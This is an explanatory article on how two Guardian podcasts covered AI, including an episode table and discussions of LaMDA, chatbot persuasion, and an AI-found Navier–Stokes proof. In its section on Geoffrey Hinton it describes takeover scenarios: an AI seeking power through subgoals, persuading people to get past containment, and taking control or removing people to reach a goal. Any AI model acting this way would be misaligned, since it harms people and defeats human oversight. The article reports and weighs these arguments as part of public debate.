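# AI on the Guardian's podcasts Today in Focus and Science Weekly

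## What are Today in Focus and Science Weekly, and which AI episodes have they made?

*Today in Focus* and *Science Weekly* are podcasts from the Guardian, a British newspaper. *Today in Focus* covers one news story every weekday, usually in about half an hour. *Science Weekly* appears twice a week, covers health, technology and the environment as well as science, and mostly runs for 15 to 20 minutes. Both podcasts cover AI when it makes news, among other subjects such as hantavirus, cold plunges and the return to the moon. Most of the people who explain AI on them are Guardian reporters and academic researchers.

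### The daily news programme

The Guardian launched *Today in Focus* in November 2018. *What The Guardian has learned from five years of daily news podcasting* (Tobitt, 2023), an article in the trade title Press Gazette, gives that month, as does an excerpt from Digiday, another trade outlet, in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. Byrne's *Podcasting comes of age* gives October, but November is more likely because the first episode was about the election of Jair Bolsonaro as president of Brazil, and he won the deciding vote on 28 October. Podcast directories don't help settle the date, and one gives 2025 as the programme's first year.

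Nicole Jackson, who was executive producer at the launch and later became the Guardian's head of audio, told Tobitt that the team soon decided against a roundtable discussion. They wanted storytelling, with reporting from abroad, field recordings and documentary-style sound design. Michael Safi, one of the two lead presenters at the time, said the host assumes no knowledge, sits down with someone who has it, and works the subject out step by step on the listener's behalf. That is a good way to explain a chatbot to somebody who has never wondered how one works. It probably has a drawback too, because a host who plays the learner is better placed to ask what a claim means than whether it is true.

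The first host of *Today in Focus* was Anushka Asthana, previously the Guardian's joint political editor. Safi and Nosheen Iqbal took over in July 2021. By the late-2024 US election, the hosts were Safi and Helen Pidd. By January 2026, the podcast's blurb listed Pidd, Iqbal and Annie Kelly as the morning hosts and Lucy Hough as the presenter of a new evening edition, *The Latest*.

Newsworks' *The Guardian's Today in Focus expands with new evening video edition* describes the plan for *The Latest*, in which Hough talks to a Guardian editor or reporter about the story of the day for ten minutes or less. It was planned for 5pm each weekday, on video and audio, in the same feed as the main show. In practice, some editions run to 12 minutes. The Guardian had already released short "Extra" episodes on breaking news, and a 2025 list of *Today in Focus* episodes includes several that last between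 8 and 18 minutes. An edition of *The Latest* is long enough to cover the day's news but leaves very little time to explain how the technology works.

*Today in Focus* has a large and loyal audience, at least on the Guardian's own figures. Tobitt reports that the programme passed 250 million listens in November 2023. Over roughly 1,300 weekdays, that is about 190,000 listens an episode, though a "listen" may well include people who stopped after the introduction. 76% of the audience had listened for at least a year and 35% for more than three years. Women made up 52%, and the share aged 25 to 34 was above average. Within months of its launch, the programme accounted for a quarter of all listens to Guardian podcasts, according to the Digiday excerpt in Nieman Lab. Reuters Institute's *Daily news podcasts*, written during the coronavirus pandemic, places it alongside the New York Times's *The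 Daily* as a show with a large daily following. None of these figures covers *Science Weekly*.

### The science programme

*Science Weekly* is much older than *Today in Focus*. In a blog post of 26 May 2006, *The Guardian Science Podcasts*, Trodden (2006) wrote that the Guardian had been producing a weekly science podcast "for the last couple of months", which puts the start in about March 2006. Here too a directory is badly wrong, as its page for the Guardian's *Science Weekly* begins the run in 2024.

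In its early years, Science Weekly had a magazine format. The Guardian's *Science Weekly for January 8*, hosted by Alok Jha with regulars Ian Sample and James Randerson, covered the case for a British astronaut, celebrity pseudoscience and whether animals can be gay. Sample, the paper's science editor, now presents the programme with Madeleine Finlay, a science writer and producer. Most episodes cover one subject, but occasionally the hosts pick three stories from the week. Guests are usually academics and the Guardian's specialist reporters, including science correspondents Nicola Davis and Hannah Devlin.

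People from each programme have appeared on the other. Sample was the guest on *Today in Focus* in September 2025 for an episode about weight-loss jabs. Safi, who has since left *Today in Focus* and presents *Black Box*, the Guardian's separate podcast series about AI, joined Sample and Finlay for a live *Science Weekly* in September 2026. Kings Place's *The Guardian Science Weekly x Black Box* advertised it as a 90-minute event at the London Podcast Festival.

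Of 50 consecutive episodes of the Guardian's *Science Weekly* listed in a directory, from 4 December 2025 to 14 May 2026, four have AI as a main subject and two more touch on it. The 2025 list of *Today in Focus* also has 50 episodes, from June, September and October. Two of those involve AI. One is about driverless taxis, and the other is about the pornography industry and has AI girlfriends in its title. A regular listener would have heard about AI about once a month on *Science Weekly* and less often on *Today in Focus*, which is daily.

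### Questioning a reporter, questioning a researcher

Both programmes rely on interviews, so what a listener learns depends a good deal on who is answering. In the Guardian's *Mythos* episode of April 2026, Sample questioned Aisha Down, who covers AI for the paper, about the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold a powerful model from the public. A reporter suits a story like that because she can put events in order and compare a company's announcement with the doubts of outside experts, but the listener gets the technical judgment second-hand. *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?* takes the same approach with Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist from outside the paper.

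A researcher is the better guest for explaining how something works or what a study measured. In the Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023), Mihaela van der Schaar, an expert in machine learning in medicine, talked about patient care. But a single researcher offers only one opinion, and guests often have something to promote. When Michael Wooldridge appeared on *Science Weekly* in December 2023, he was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures on AI. Thomas Costello, a psychologist who talked to *Science Weekly* about using AI against conspiracy theories, had published on the question. The author Michael Pollan had a new book. This doesn't make them wrong, and a guest who has just spent years on a subject is often the right one to ask, but the timing of publications and lectures influenced which views of AI were aired.

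Many episodes feature both journalists and researchers. In the Guardian's *Is AI making us stupid?* (2025), Sample heard from his co-host Finlay and the neuroscientist Sam Gilbert. An April 2026 episode of *Today in Focus* on violence against AI companies featured the reporter Nick Robins-Early and the researcher Sean Fleming. The closest to a panel is the *Live episode* on AI companions, in which a roboticist and an ethicist joined Sample and Finlay on stage. None of the published descriptions mentions a debate between guests who disagree, so the host has to raise the opposing arguments.

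### Some terms

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers in ordinary language. Today's chatbots use large language models, a kind of AI that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Engineers do not write the rules that the network ends up following, so they cannot look up why it gave a particular answer.

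An existential risk is a danger that could kill all people or permanently end their control over their future. A world in which everyone survives, but machines make the decisions and nobody can take back control, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. People who think talk of existential risk is a distraction tend to point to present harms, the damage AI already does, such as false information, exploited labour or harm to users' mental health.

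### The AI episodes

The table lists the main AI episodes that podcast directories show between November 2023 and September 2026. Each row is based on the Guardian's short description of the episode's subject and guests, not on the audio or a transcript. These descriptions are good evidence of who spoke and about what, but not of what they concluded.

Three of the episodes are about the AI summits, a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. One came out during the Bletchley meeting, another edition of *Science Weekly* covered the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a third looked ahead to the Paris summit of February 2025.

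| Date | Programme | Title | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2023 | Science Weekly | Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries: how AI will transform science | Mihaela van der Schaar, with Ian Sample | Benefits of AI for science and medicine |
| 19 Dec 2023 | Science Weekly | Can machines ever be like us? Prof Michael Wooldridge on the future of AI | Michael Wooldridge, AI researcher | Where AI is going; human intelligence |
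| 2 Mar 2024 | Science Weekly | The Guardian's new podcast series about AI: Black Box – prologue | Michael Safi | Trailer episode for *Black Box* |
| Late May 2024 | Science Weekly | Election risks, safety summits and Scarlett Johansson: the week in AI | Alex Hern, UK technology editor | Seoul summit, elections, a disputed chatbot voice |
| 20 Sept 2024 | Science Weekly | Live episode: will AI make a good companion? | Tony Prescott, Mhairi Aitken | AI companions |
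| Early Oct 2024 | Science Weekly | Could AI help fight conspiracy theories? | Thomas Costello, psychologist | AI as a tool of persuasion |
| 6 Feb 2025 | Science Weekly | DeepSeek, weapons and climate? What's on the table at the Paris AI summit? | Dan Milmo, global technology editor; young people | Agenda of the Paris summit |
| 30 Sept 2025 | Today in Focus | OnlyFans, AI girlfriends and 'stepdads': the porn industry in 2025 | Amelia Gentleman, reporter | The porn industry |
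| 28 Oct 2025 | Today in Focus | Is London ready for driverless taxis? | Gwyn Topham, Johana Bhuiyan, reporters | Self-driving cars |
| 2 Dec 2025 | Science Weekly | Is AI making us stupid? | Sam Gilbert, neuroscientist | AI and critical thinking |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Science Weekly | What bots talk about when they think humans aren't listening | Aisha Down, AI reporter | Moltbook, a social network for AI assistants |
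| 3 Mar 2026 | Science Weekly | Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war? | Chris Stokel-Walker, technology journalist | Military use of AI |
| 24 Mar 2026 | Science Weekly | What sets human consciousness apart in the age of AI? | Michael Pollan, author | Consciousness |
| 21 Apr 2026 | Science Weekly | Mythos: are fears over new AI model panic or PR? | Aisha Down | Anthropic's decision to withhold a model |
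| 24 Apr 2026 | Today in Focus | Will the backlash against AI turn violent? | Nick Robins-Early, Sean Fleming | Attacks on OpenAI and the home of its chief executive |
| 28 May 2026 | Science Weekly | Are robots nearing their ChatGPT moment? | Not in the shortened description | Humanoid robots and China |
| 6 Sept 2026 | Science Weekly | Introducing Black Box: The Chatbots | Michael Safi | Trailer episode for the second series |
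| 13 Sept 2026 | Science Weekly | Live episode: how AI is reshaping our minds | Michael Safi | Chatbots and their users |
| 17 Sept 2026 | Science Weekly | The week that changed maths for ever | Not in the shortened description | OpenAI's solution of a major mathematics problem |

Four other *Science Weekly* episodes deal with AI in passing. Their subjects are the 2024 Nobel prizes, replacing animal tests, a study of biased autocomplete tools, and helium, which the AI industry needs.

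The kind of guest on *Science Weekly* seems to have changed. Five of its eight episodes in the table from 2023 to 2025 feature an academic. Six of the eight from 2026 have a named guest, and all of those guests are journalists or authors. This may be because AI had become a running news story by then, centred on companies and governments, but with so few episodes it may also be chance.

The table is far from complete, especially for *Today in Focus*. That programme has only three rows because the directory lists behind them cover so little of its run, chiefly parts of June, September and October 2025 and a few days of April 2026, so the count doesn't show how often it covered AI. For *Science Weekly* the lists are continuous from mid-November 2023 to early March 2024, from October 2024 to early February 2025, and from the end of October 2025 to June 2026. Outside those periods the table has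 single episodes at best, and it has nothing after 17 September 2026. The worst gap is before November 2023, where the table has no episodes. It therefore misses roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, including a January 2023 *Science Weekly* episode about ChatGPT.

Podcast directories are an unreliable record of both shows. Apple's page for *Today in Focus* had 723 episodes in early 2026, although the programme had made around 1,300 in its first five years. One directory lists 890 episodes of *Science Weekly* and still names Jha as the host, while another has offered 161. Titles also vary, and one list of *Science Weekly* episodes gives the Pollan episode as "What sets human consciousness apart from AI?" The dates in the table come from the directories. Two directories give the same date for the *Mythos* episode, but any of the dates could differ by a day from the Guardian's website.

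## What did the episodes say AI can do, and how does it affect the people who use it?

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, both podcasts covered a Google engineer who believed that a chatbot had feelings. In September 2026, *Science Weekly* covered an AI system that had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Episodes between those dates covered essay writing, conspiracy theories, companionship and robots. This section also relies on the Guardian's descriptions of the episodes.

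### The engineer and the chatbot

The engineer was Blake Lemoine, and the chatbot was LaMDA, a large language model that Google had built for conversation. Alex Hern, then one of the Guardian's technology journalists, told the story on *Today in Focus*. In its one-sentence description, the Guardian says the episode covers recent developments in AI and how a Google employee "became convinced" that a chatbot was sentient, meaning able to feel. In *How Google's chatbot works* (2022), a 12-minute *Science Weekly* episode from 16 June, the AI researcher Kate Crawford explained to Ian Sample how LaMDA works and why nobody should worry about the inner life of software "for now".

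Lemoine's evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA talked about having feelings and fearing death. This is weak evidence because people constantly write about their feelings and about dying, so a program trained to continue human text will do the same when a conversation heads that way. Lemoine also encouraged this by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing, and a denial from LaMDA would have been just as uninformative. Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine the following month.

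Pointing out that a chatbot only predicts text was a good answer to Lemoine, because it is a reason to distrust what a chatbot says about itself. But it was a poor guide to what later models would be able to do, since predicting text doesn't obviously limit the problems a model can solve.

### ChatGPT and writing for a living

*How will ChatGPT transform creative work?* came out on 26 January 2023, the week Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar investment in ChatGPT. Sample asked John Naughton, a professor who writes about technology for the Observer, how the chatbot worked, and asked the author Patrick Jackson how it would change publishing. In its episode description, the Guardian credits ChatGPT with "convincing essays, stories and even song lyrics", a much bigger claim than anyone had made for LaMDA on the programme seven months earlier. The description doesn't include Naughton's explanation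 or Jackson's forecast, so it contains no prediction by either man that could be checked.

The model behind ChatGPT works out how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had people rate its answers and adjusted the model to produce more of the kind they liked. The original ChatGPT did not look anything up, which is why it could write a decent song and also invent a reference.

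Chatbots affected publishing almost at once. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions because it was receiving so many chatbot-written stories. That September, Amazon limited self-publishing authors on its service to three new titles a day. In both cases the problem was the quantity of text. A magazine editor has to read a bad story before rejecting it, so stories that are easy to produce create work for other people even if nobody wants to buy them.

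### Changing people's minds

The October 2024 *Science Weekly* episode *Could AI help fight conspiracy theories?* covered a possible benefit of chatbots to their users. Sample spoke to the psychologist Thomas Costello, then at American University, about his study of whether chatbots could lead people away from conspiracy beliefs.

Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had published the study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in the journal *Science* the month before. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the main group, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory, and it could answer the specific evidence each person had given. People in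 the control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

Belief in the main group fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The researchers had a professional fact-checker assess 128 of the model's claims, and the fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

This result is striking because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs and that evidence barely changes them. It is also easy to overstate. Someone who begins at 80 and drops by a fifth ends at 64, which still counts as believing the theory. The participants had also volunteered for the conversation, and committed believers may not agree to talk to a chatbot that has been told to correct them. The researchers had the chatbot argue for the truth, and there is no reason to think it would stop being persuasive if it were told to argue for a falsehood.

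### Whether AI makes people think less

The December 2025 episode "Is AI making us stupid?" was about a slower effect on users. The Guardian says "some researchers" worry that relying on AI to do in seconds what used to take people hours or days could weaken their ability to tackle hard problems and think critically. Sam Gilbert, the neuroscientist on the episode, studies cognitive offloading, which is using something outside the head, such as a list or a phone, to do a mental task.

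The Guardian doesn't name the studies that Gilbert discussed. His own earlier experiments suggest that saving reminders to a device can help memory overall but leave people stuck when the device fails. People who could save the most important items also remembered the less important ones better, apparently because they had more room in memory for them. But when the experimenters took the device away, people had forgotten much of what they had saved.

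*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the best-known study of chatbots and thinking that year. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. That probably means they were less involved in the writing, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at thinking. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write unaided, far too few to say much about lasting harm. To find out whether AI makes people stupid, researchers would have to follow users for years and compare them with similar people who don't use it, which is getting harder as more people use AI.

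### *Black Box*

*Black Box* is Michael Safi's series on AI, and *Science Weekly* shared its prologue with listeners. The Guardian (2024) released the prologue on 29 February 2024 and six more episodes by 21 March. The title refers to a device whose insides nobody can see. The first full episode applies the phrase to both the human brain and the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent.

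Much of the series is about people who became attached to a program. In the prologue, a woman the Guardian calls Hannah has met "Noah", who has changed her life for the better, but she also has concerns about him. Another episode is about Eugenia Kuyda, who created the companion app Replika. People downloaded it millions of times, and both its effects on users and the backlash were stronger than she had expected.

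The 14 March episode tells two cancer stories involving quite different abilities. In Montana, Lee Johnson turned to an AI chatbot after learning that his wife, Yokie, was ill. In Massachusetts, Regina Barzilay, a professor who had had cancer herself, built a system that can detect the disease years before a human would. Barzilay's system can be tested by comparing its warnings with who later falls ill, but no such test exists for what the chatbot gave Johnson. Church Times' *Podcast review* (2025) describes the chatbot as a wise guide and companion that even offered spiritual advice. The reviewer, whose own role involves giving guidance, notes that a chatbot is available at any hour and can simulate infinite patience.

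In other episodes, AI harms people who never chose to use it. Safi spent six months trying to find out who was behind a company that makes deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, usually of real people. Another episode is about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a crime he hadn't committed, after they used facial recognition software that wrongly matched his photograph to a suspect.

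According to Kings Place, the London venue that later hosted the live show, the series reached number one in the UK news podcast chart and Apple picked it as one of the best podcasts of 2024.

*Science Weekly* covered AI companionship that September in a live episode with Tony Prescott, a professor of computational robotics at Sheffield University, and Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The Guardian says the subject raises "challenging questions" about technology's role in people's personal lives, but doesn't say how either guest answered them.

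Two years later, the second series, *Black Box: The Chatbots*, focused on how chatbots affect the minds of the people who talk to them. Sample interviewed Safi about it in a live *Science Weekly*, which the Guardian recorded on 3 September 2026 and released ten days later. The episode lasts 1 hour 22 minutes, about four times the usual length. In its advance listing, Kings Place mentioned people who claimed to have brought their chatbots to life, made groundbreaking scientific discoveries with them, or gained knowledge nobody else has. It called these delusions the extreme edge of something much bigger, a quiet change in what and how everyone thinks.

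Lemoine, an engineer, believed that a chatbot had an inner life, which was unusual enough in 2022 to make international news. By 2026 there were enough people with similar beliefs for a podcast series. Costello's study helps to explain how this could happen. His chatbot had instructions to disagree with people, but someone alone with an ordinary chatbot is using a program that developers have trained to give answers people like. The same patient, tailored replies could then strengthen a false belief instead of weakening it.

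There is much less evidence for the broader claim that AI is changing how everyone thinks. Accounts of individual delusions can show that these delusions happen and what they are like, but not how common they are or whether the people would have become unwell without a chatbot.

### Robots

Until 2026, nearly everything the episodes described chatbots doing happened on a screen. *Are robots nearing their ChatGPT moment?*, released on 28 May 2026, starts with Lightning, a robot that ran the Beijing half marathon in April nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record. Sample's guests were Amy Hawkins, the Guardian's senior China correspondent, and Nathan Lepora, professor of robotics and AI at Bristol University. China leads the field, and its government has pledged to invest more than £100bn in robotics over 20 years.

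A half marathon is a limited test of a robot's general ability, because the robot repeats one movement on a road that people have cleared for it. The Guardian also asks what needs to happen before robots can clean homes and weed gardens, so the programme evidently didn't treat the race as proof that household robots had arrived. To weed a garden, a robot must tell seedlings from weeds and pull the weeds without crushing the seedlings. Chatbots learned from a vast stock of existing writing, but there is no comparable stock of data on the forces and movements of a human hand. Robots were already entering the workforce, though, which would have seemed far-fetched at the time of LaMDA.

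### The mathematics problem

"The week that changed maths for ever", a 15-minute episode from 17 September 2026, is about a problem that had defeated people for nearly a century. The Guardian's description doesn't name it, but it must be the Navier–Stokes problem, to which OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

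The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that doesn't compress, and whose density is set to 1, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (roughly, its thickness) and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in smaller and smaller spaces. The viscosity term, ν∇²u, smooths the motion out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can reach a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, despite this smoothing. OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form in a finite time. At that point the equations fail to describe real water, in which nothing becomes infinite.

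Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work involved 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The problem was one of six still unsolved out of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and to verify it.

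Unlike the discoveries in the Kings Place listing, this one was checked with Lean, which tests whether a proof is valid. A chatbot's praise isn't good evidence that an idea is right, because chatbots readily tell users that their ideas are revolutionary.

People still had a part in it. OpenAI started the search on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with a lot of help from both companies' AI tools, and had made a breakthrough in August. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after it received information about their work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put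 into its coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. The proof is correct either way. But a rumour that a problem has been solved helps anyone deciding what to work on, so the 88 hours probably make the system look slightly more capable than it is.

### How mathematicians responded

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains the text and lists the signatories, including Terence Tao. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark.

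The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Now a machine can produce a solution without that understanding. The medallists also say that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work. They fear that "mass production" of true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

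Tao's signature was especially significant. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before. In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had started planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

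The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) on the day the *Science Weekly* episode came out. He begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, which failed but taught him a lot. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, as it does with some human work.

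Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, but his historical point is fair. Both sides expect people to do the interpreting. They disagree about whether people will keep up, and whether anyone will still want to spend years learning how. Given the 88 hours per proof, the medallists seem to have the stronger case for now. The disagreement also raises Gilbert's question about offloading for a whole profession.

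Green (2026) reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Ben Green says mathematicians can see the progress for themselves, in reply to the common charge that such warnings are hype from AI companies.

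## How did the episodes present the warning that AI could threaten humanity?

On 9 May 2023, *Today in Focus* ran an episode about Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just left Google and was warning that AI might take control away from people. Alex Hern, who had told the LaMDA story on the programme a year earlier, had interviewed Hinton for the Guardian, and his written version came out on 5 May. The account below is based on that article, not the audio, so the episode may have used different parts of what Hinton said.

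### Hinton and his departure from Google

Hinton, who was 75 at the time, is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He worked on neural networks for decades while many other researchers were trying to build AI out of logic. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he explains that people call him the "godfather of AI" because so few others believed in the approach. In the 1980s he helped popularise backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks still learn. He joined Google in 2013, and one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, became a leading scientist at OpenAI, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

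Hinton left Google to speak freely about his fears, according to *Careful what you wish for* (Naughton, 2023), an article by the professor who had explained ChatGPT on *Science Weekly*. Brown, who covered one of his talks for the business school MIT Sloan, also cites Hinton's age and his change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton told Hern that he had left on good terms and had no objection to what Google was doing. His warning was an argument about the technology in general, which anyone can examine, not a whistleblower's disclosure of secret evidence about a Google product.

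### Hinton's argument

For most of his career, Hinton built neural networks partly to find out how the brain learns. He told Hern he had recently decided that the largest models might learn much better than the brain.

Backpropagation trains a network by comparing its prediction with the right answer, working backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusting every connection slightly. In an interview with MIT Technology Review the same week, Hinton said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suspected that backpropagation was a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses.

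That is a fair comparison of how much knowledge fits into a connection, but it leaves out how much experience each learner needs. A child learns to talk after hearing tens of millions of words, while the largest models train on trillions. Hinton acknowledged to Hern that brains also use far less energy, running on about 30 watts.

His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Suppose that engineers run n copies of a network and give each copy different text to read. For any one connection, copy number 1 works out an adjustment signal g₁, copy number 2 works out g₂, and so on. The engineers average the signals and make the same change in every copy:

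new strength = old strength − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Every copy now benefits from text that only one of them read. This works because the copies are identical, so a given connection does the same job in each. People's brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in someone else's head. People must instead teach each other by talking and by imitation, which Hinton called very inefficient. He also pointed out that a digital system can outlive its hardware, because engineers can store the connection strengths and load them into a new machine.

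This describes how companies train models, and it is the strongest part of his case. It applies less well to a chatbot in daily use, because most chatbots don't change their connections during a conversation. A fact that a user tells one copy doesn't reach the other copies unless the company later trains on it.

Hinton told Hern that he had once expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but no longer thought there was that much time. He said he knew of no good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He thought keeping a more intelligent system off the internet wouldn't be enough to control it, because it could still persuade the people it talked to.

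A system that could take control might have no reason to do so. Hinton gave a possible reason in a BBC interview that Taylor (2023) reported, where he described a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power. He explained that someone might let a machine set its own subgoals, the smaller aims that help it reach a larger one. More power helps with almost any aim, so a machine that plans well might seek it even if nobody had mentioned power.

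Hinton's reasoning is sound for a machine that chooses the plan most likely to succeed, but a machine that gave enough weight to staying within its instructions would accept a lower chance of success. In 2023 it was an open question whether companies could reliably build such a machine, and Hinton's argument doesn't settle it.

Hinton offered Hern no remedy, saying that he was not a policy expert and wanted the people who understood the technology best to think hard about the danger. The same week he compared AI with climate change, where the answer is to stop burning carbon. With AI, he said, "It's not at all clear what you should do", a remark quoted in the headline of *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023). That October he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety (Fortune, 2023).

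Hinton acknowledged in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that "nobody really knows what's going to happen." Of the two scientists who shared his Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio had the same fears, but Yann LeCun expected AI to bring positive change, according to Lambert's (2023) New Statesman profile of Hinton. An episode built on one interview with Hinton was a good way to hear the argument at length, but a listener could easily have taken it for the settled view of the field.

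### How his view has changed

By 2025 Hinton still had the same worry. He told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that his greatest fear was that digital beings would turn out to be "a better form of intelligence than people". But he now had an idea of what to do about it. He told the podcast One Decision that there was no chance of stopping AI development, and that the only hope was to work out how to make a superintelligent AI benevolent. At a conference that year he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. A baby has a good deal of control over its far more intelligent mother because she cares about it, which is an exception to the rule he had given Hern. The proposal is more of a goal than a method, since nobody knows how to train such an instinct into a model and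 confirm that it is there.

In 2026 Hinton's demands became more specific. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he spoke at a closed briefing for members of the US Congress in September and said afterwards that lawmakers might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

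In an interview with the Atlantic that month, which Ma also covers, he gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But understanding what people want isn't the same as caring about it, and Hinton said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have. He thought that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, simply to get things done.

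The Guardian interviewed Hinton again in October for an article by Leyland Cecco. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. On the day the article appeared, he, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists called in an open letter for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

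Constantin also reports Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes its money from AI chips, said in September that this figure had no basis in science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%. Bus companies can estimate their risk from past crashes, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Huang is right that the figure is a personal judgment, but that doesn't make the danger small.

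In November, Hinton said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, and that proper regulation may not come without a serious incident, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. He also told Channel 4 News there was a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate people, though they could still do a lot to prevent it. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. So the warning is now more urgent than the one *Today in Focus* listeners heard in 2023, with a much shorter timeline, but it also offers more hope of prevention.

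### Michael Wooldridge on *Science Weekly*

In December 2023, *Science Weekly* ran a 20-minute Christmas special with Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who had worked on AI for more than 30 years. Nicola Davis asked him how AI would develop, what makes human intelligence unique and "what really keeps him awake at night", according to the Guardian's *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023). The episode description doesn't include his answers, so it doesn't show what fears or doubts he expressed.

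In May 2023, less than two weeks after the Hinton episode, Wooldridge told the Guardian that disinformation was his number one worry about AI, because elections were coming in Britain and the US and AI could produce falsehoods on an industrial scale. His book *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) has a chapter on how people imagine AI might go wrong, where stories of a machine uprising belong, and another on how it might actually go wrong. Wooldridge knows the technology as well as almost anyone, so his view shows that expertise doesn't necessarily lead to fear of extinction. But his belief that disinformation is the more pressing problem doesn't show that loss of control won't happen later.

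### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

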